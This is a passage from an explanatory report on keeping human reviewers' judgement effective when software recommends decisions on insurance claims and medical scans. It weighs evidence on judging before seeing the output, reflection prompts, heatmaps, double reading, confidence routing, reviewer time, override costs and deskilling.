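For the flagged claims, the usual questions are whether the reviewers had authority, had access to the evidence and influenced the result. If they refused 95 of every 100 flagged claims, although most of the claims were honest, a court might well conclude that the software had made the decisions.

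Clearing a mammogram without a human reading is legally similar but much more serious for the patient. The AITIC trial tested a strategy in which software would clear almost two thirds of scans, and a mistake could delay a woman's cancer diagnosis. Screening uses health data, so an EU programme would again need her explicit consent or a suitable law. She might reasonably consent, because the strategy found more cancers overall. If the programme relied on her consent, she would also have the right to ask for human intervention, such as having a radiologist read her scan. But women whose cancers the software missed would get the same letter as others with normal results, so they would have little reason to ask.

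## Which arrangements keep the reviewer's judgement effective?

The laws on human review mostly cover who reviews a record and what they must read. An employer that also wants its reviewers to catch the software's mistakes can change when they see its output, how many people read each record, how much time they get and what happens when they disagree. Researchers have tested some of these measures in working screening programmes, and others only in experiments:

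| Measure | Main cost | Evidence from live services |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Good advice may come too late to matter | Breast screening programmes use versions of it, but haven't tested it separately |
| Prompts that force reflection | Time and annoyance | None: the main test used online volunteers |
| Explanations, such as heatmaps | Can make wrong advice more convincing | None: the tests were experiments |
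| Independent double reading with arbitration | A second reader for every record | Routine in European breast screening |
| Routing by confidence | Mistakes among records that nobody reads | Trials of lighter reading; leaving scans unread only alongside normal reading or in calculations |
| More time, and freedom to disagree | More staff | No controlled tests: the evidence comes from court cases, inquiries and company records |

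### Judging the record first

Hiding a recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement is one way to stop it from shaping her first impression. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the software's results together with the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the results.

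The software gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or above. Vets who saw the results immediately recorded 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for vets who judged first. The flag's influence is clearest near the threshold. Vets who saw the results immediately recorded 20% of findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those that scored just above it, a rise of 28 points. Among vets who judged first, the rise was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They revised too few diagnoses for the flag to explain much of this rise, which probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two rises is a rough measure of how much the flag influenced the vets who saw the results immediately.

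Judging first didn't take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual vets varied so much that a small study could easily miss a modest difference.

The bigger drawback was that vets who judged first rarely used the software's advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those where the software disagreed with them, even though the software alone was right 94% of the time and the two groups of vets were right 90% and 91% of the time. Where the correct answer was least disputed, vets who judged first did a little better than the other group when the software was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and a little worse when it was right (94%, compared with 96%). These differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that judging first makes reviewers more independent without necessarily making them more accurate.

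PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, used a version of this in ordinary work. Its "safety net" alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan herself. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the alert appeared for 0.9% of the women in the AI group, so it added little time overall. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, compared with 5% for the vets. The design may partly explain the difference, since a vet had to go back through a list of 33 findings, while the radiologist got one alert that pointed to a place in the image and required an answer. The German alerts were also limited to the most suspicious scans, so more of them may have been worth accepting.

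An insurer would have trouble copying this for flagged claims. Reviewers who receive only flagged claims know before opening a file that the software flagged it, even if the screen hides the score and the recommendation. The insurer would have to mix in enough cleared claims, such as those from its random audits, that reviewers could not tell from a claim's presence in the queue whether it had been flagged.

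### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to discourage people from automatically accepting an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

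When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time. With the three interruptions, the figure was 27%, and the share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the interruptions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

The interruptions didn't improve overall accuracy either. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, accuracy on the other three quarters would have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. People who had to stop and think rejected more bad suggestions, but apparently they also rejected more good ones.

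The three designs didn't differ significantly, so a plain delay may work about as well as asking for an answer first. For the insurer in the running example, a 30-second delay on each of the 5,750 flagged claims would add 48 hours of waiting.

Participants found the interruptions more complex than the immediate suggestions. Those who liked or trusted their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer that picks software by asking reviewers which version they prefer could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most. The experiment took about 15 minutes and nothing serious depended on it, so it can't show whether a claims reviewer would still stop to think at the thousandth prompt.

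### Explanations and heatmaps

Explanations should help a reviewer judge whether a recommendation makes sense. In radiology, the explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most affected the software's output.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on the BI-RADS scale, so that they were wrong but still plausible. The radiologists saw the recommendation before judging some of these mammograms and after judging others.

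| Wrong recommendations that radiologists followed | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist judged first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps roughly halved the errors. Judging first made almost no difference, unlike in the study of vets. This may be because a radiologist who has already chosen a category can move to the next one without feeling that she has changed her mind much.

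This result may overstate how much the heatmaps helped. They came in the last of the three rounds, when the radiologists had more practice with the software and the images. The odds of following a wrong recommendation fell by about 62% in the raw figures, but by 44% in the researchers' adjusted analysis. The researchers also created the errors by altering the software's recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they may have contradicted the altered advice and given the radiologists a clue. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis.

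Pesapane told AuntMinnieEurope that a confident algorithm can make an error more persuasive. In a separate opinion article, he warns that heatmaps can also make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, because they show where the software found something but not why it matters. He thinks radiologists should treat them as a reason to look again.

An earlier chest X-ray experiment somewhat supports this warning. Doctors received AI advice with either the relevant area marked on the image or a more general explanation. According to RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, marking the area made doctors more likely to agree with the advice, and they spent less time considering it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that when the advice was right, doctors who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was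 wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1%. The loss is much smaller than the gain, so marks may still be worth having if the software is usually right. But neither kind of explanation helped much when the advice was wrong, as doctors in both groups still got about three quarters of those cases wrong.

### Two readers and an arbiter

Double reading has the longest record of any safeguard in real services. In Germany, if either of the two independent readers finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

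Among the 461,818 women in PRAIM, 54,337 cases went to a conference, 19,330 women were recalled and 2,881 had cancer. Doctors at the conferences dismissed about 35,000 suspicions, which spared many healthy women further tests. This required a second reading of every mammogram and a meeting of at least three doctors for about one woman in nine.

Suppose two claims reviewers each catch 70% of the software's wrong recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, so together they catch 91%. But if the software left a physiotherapy letter out of the extract and both reviewers read that extract, they will probably miss the same mistake, and the second reviewer will add almost nothing. She would add more if she read the original notes, or if she judged the claim without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's answer.

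For most women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists saw the software's results, so the other's reading was more independent than if both had seen them. An insurer could deliberately do the same by showing the software's recommendation to only one of two reviewers.

Arbitration can also overturn a correct warning. This may have happened in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where panels of radiologists were reluctant to recall women whom only the AI had flagged.

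A claims department could save money by assigning a second reviewer only to claims that the first reviewer refused. This would not catch fraudulent claims that the first reviewer released, but it would protect honest claimants for much less than it costs to read every flagged claim twice.

### Letting the software decide the clear cases

An employer can also ask people to judge fewer records. In 2022 Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms to test an approach called decision referral. The software decided the cases it confidently classified as normal or highly suspicious, and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists. The combination performed better than either the software or the radiologists alone.

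PRAIM used a milder form of this idea, in which radiologists still read every scan. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of scans that the software tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same as the 17.6% observed. Recalls would have been 15% lower.

Radiologists in the AI group found only one cancer for every 95 recalls among scans the software had tagged normal (20 cancers in 1,905 recalls), compared with one for about every six recalls among the rest. Leaving the tagged scans unread would have spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, but 20 women would have had their cancer diagnosed later or not at all. The screening programme and the women it serves have to judge whether that is acceptable, since the software's confidence can't determine it.

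The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if those were the only ones they saw. They might read them better, because cancer would be more common and their attention less likely to drift. But they might also tire faster without easy cases.

Routing records by confidence is only as reliable as the confidence scores. A record of a type that is new to the software can still get a high score, and then no person will review it unless a random audit includes it.

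A claims department also needs to treat the two ends of the scale differently. In breast screening, a highly suspicious result leads to more tests, so a false alarm does limited harm. For an insurer, the equivalent decision might be to refuse to pay. The insurer could let the software approve clear claims and send the most suspicious ones to its most experienced reviewers. California's law divides decisions about medical necessity in roughly this way.

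### What reviewers can do in a minute

None of these measures helps much if the reviewer has no time. Suppose the insurer's 5,750 flagged claims arrive in one month, and a reviewer has about 120 hours a month for reading files, after meetings, phone calls and breaks.

| Time per claim | Total time | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96 hours | 0.8 |
| 10 minutes | 958 hours | 8 |

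Whoever sets the staffing budget effectively decides how closely reviewers will read each claim. In one minute, a reviewer can read the software's summary and perhaps one document, while ten minutes gives her time to open the original notes, check the dates and look for an innocent explanation. If the insurer employs two reviewers, they have 2.5 minutes per claim, even if its policy requires them to consider all the evidence.

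Careful reading could pay for itself. In the earlier cost example, checking a claim cost $20. If that covers ten minutes of a reviewer's time, each minute costs $2, and the extra nine minutes on every flagged claim would cost $103,500. A missed fraud cost $1,980, so the longer review would break even if it caught 53 more of the 800 frauds in the queue. This calculation leaves out any benefit to the 4,950 honest claimants.

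If the budget is fixed, the two reviewers can divide their 240 hours unevenly. They could give every claim one minute and still have time to spend ten minutes on 961 of them. A sensible rule would let a reviewer release a claim after one minute but require ten before she refuses one. If the one-minute check caught every fraud, the 961 longer reviews would cover all 800 frauds and 161 honest claims that seemed doubtful. In practice, she would release some frauds too quickly, but honest people would be much less likely to lose their money because of a summary.

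### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer may have time to spot a mistake but not to correct it. To reject a recommendation, reviewers must give a written explanation in the Home Office's IPIC tool, and would have needed a manager's approval under CSG's design for Michigan.

Random overrides make the results of accurate software worse, and requiring a short explanation could discourage careless ones. But the paperwork adds up when many recommendations are wrong. Suppose the insurer's software recommends refusing every flagged claim, and each override takes five minutes of paperwork. Releasing all 4,950 honest claims would take 412 hours of paperwork, and the two reviewers have only 240 hours for all their work. They would have to sign thousands of refusals they knew were wrong or leave the claims undecided.

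The insurer could remove this pressure by requiring reasons for every refusal, since refusals are the decisions that can harm claimants. This would apply regardless of what the software recommended, and a reviewer could release a claim with one click. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the software or its output overrides their judgement. After a year, these notes would show where the tool tends to fail in their department. At perhaps 20 seconds each, 4,950 such notes would take about 28 hours.

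Performance targets can have the same effect as paperwork. At naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, staff allegedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from the software's predictions. If the insurer scored its reviewers on how often they agreed with recommendations to refuse, a reviewer who judged every claim correctly would score 13.9%, because only 800 of the 5,750 flagged claims are fraudulent, while one who approved every recommendation without reading it would score 100%. Rewarding disagreement would be no better, since reviewers could raise their scores by overriding good recommendations. Scoring reviewers on a mix of seeded errors and correct recommendations would at least reward the right decisions.

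### Does the skill fade?

A reviewer with time and authority can still lose the ability to judge a record without help. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators would lose skills they rarely used, and a study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that this can happen to doctors who use AI.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing those from before and after the doctors began using AI for other patients. Sánchez reports that across 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

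That is a loss of about a fifth, but the study was observational. Comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between them, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The study prompted letters in the same journal, including one by Levartovsky and Kopylov, who cite research on automation bias.

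A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
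|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. Inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but the researchers didn't find that they had learned to find more without it.

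For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish drop corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies measured slightly different things. A smaller loss is still possible. The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still gaining practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

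Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among six doctors in Kraków, those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain much of that.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre mentions both the view that some people may not mind doctors losing skill, as long as doctors and AI together find more disease, and the reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. The reply seems stronger for any service that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard, because reviewers can't correct the software with a skill they have lost.

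An employer could have reviewers judge some records without the software. Doing this for 5% of the insurer's flagged claims, at ten minutes each, would take about 48 hours a month. The practice would show whether reviewers' unaided decisions were getting worse. It might also keep their skills from fading, though neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested that.
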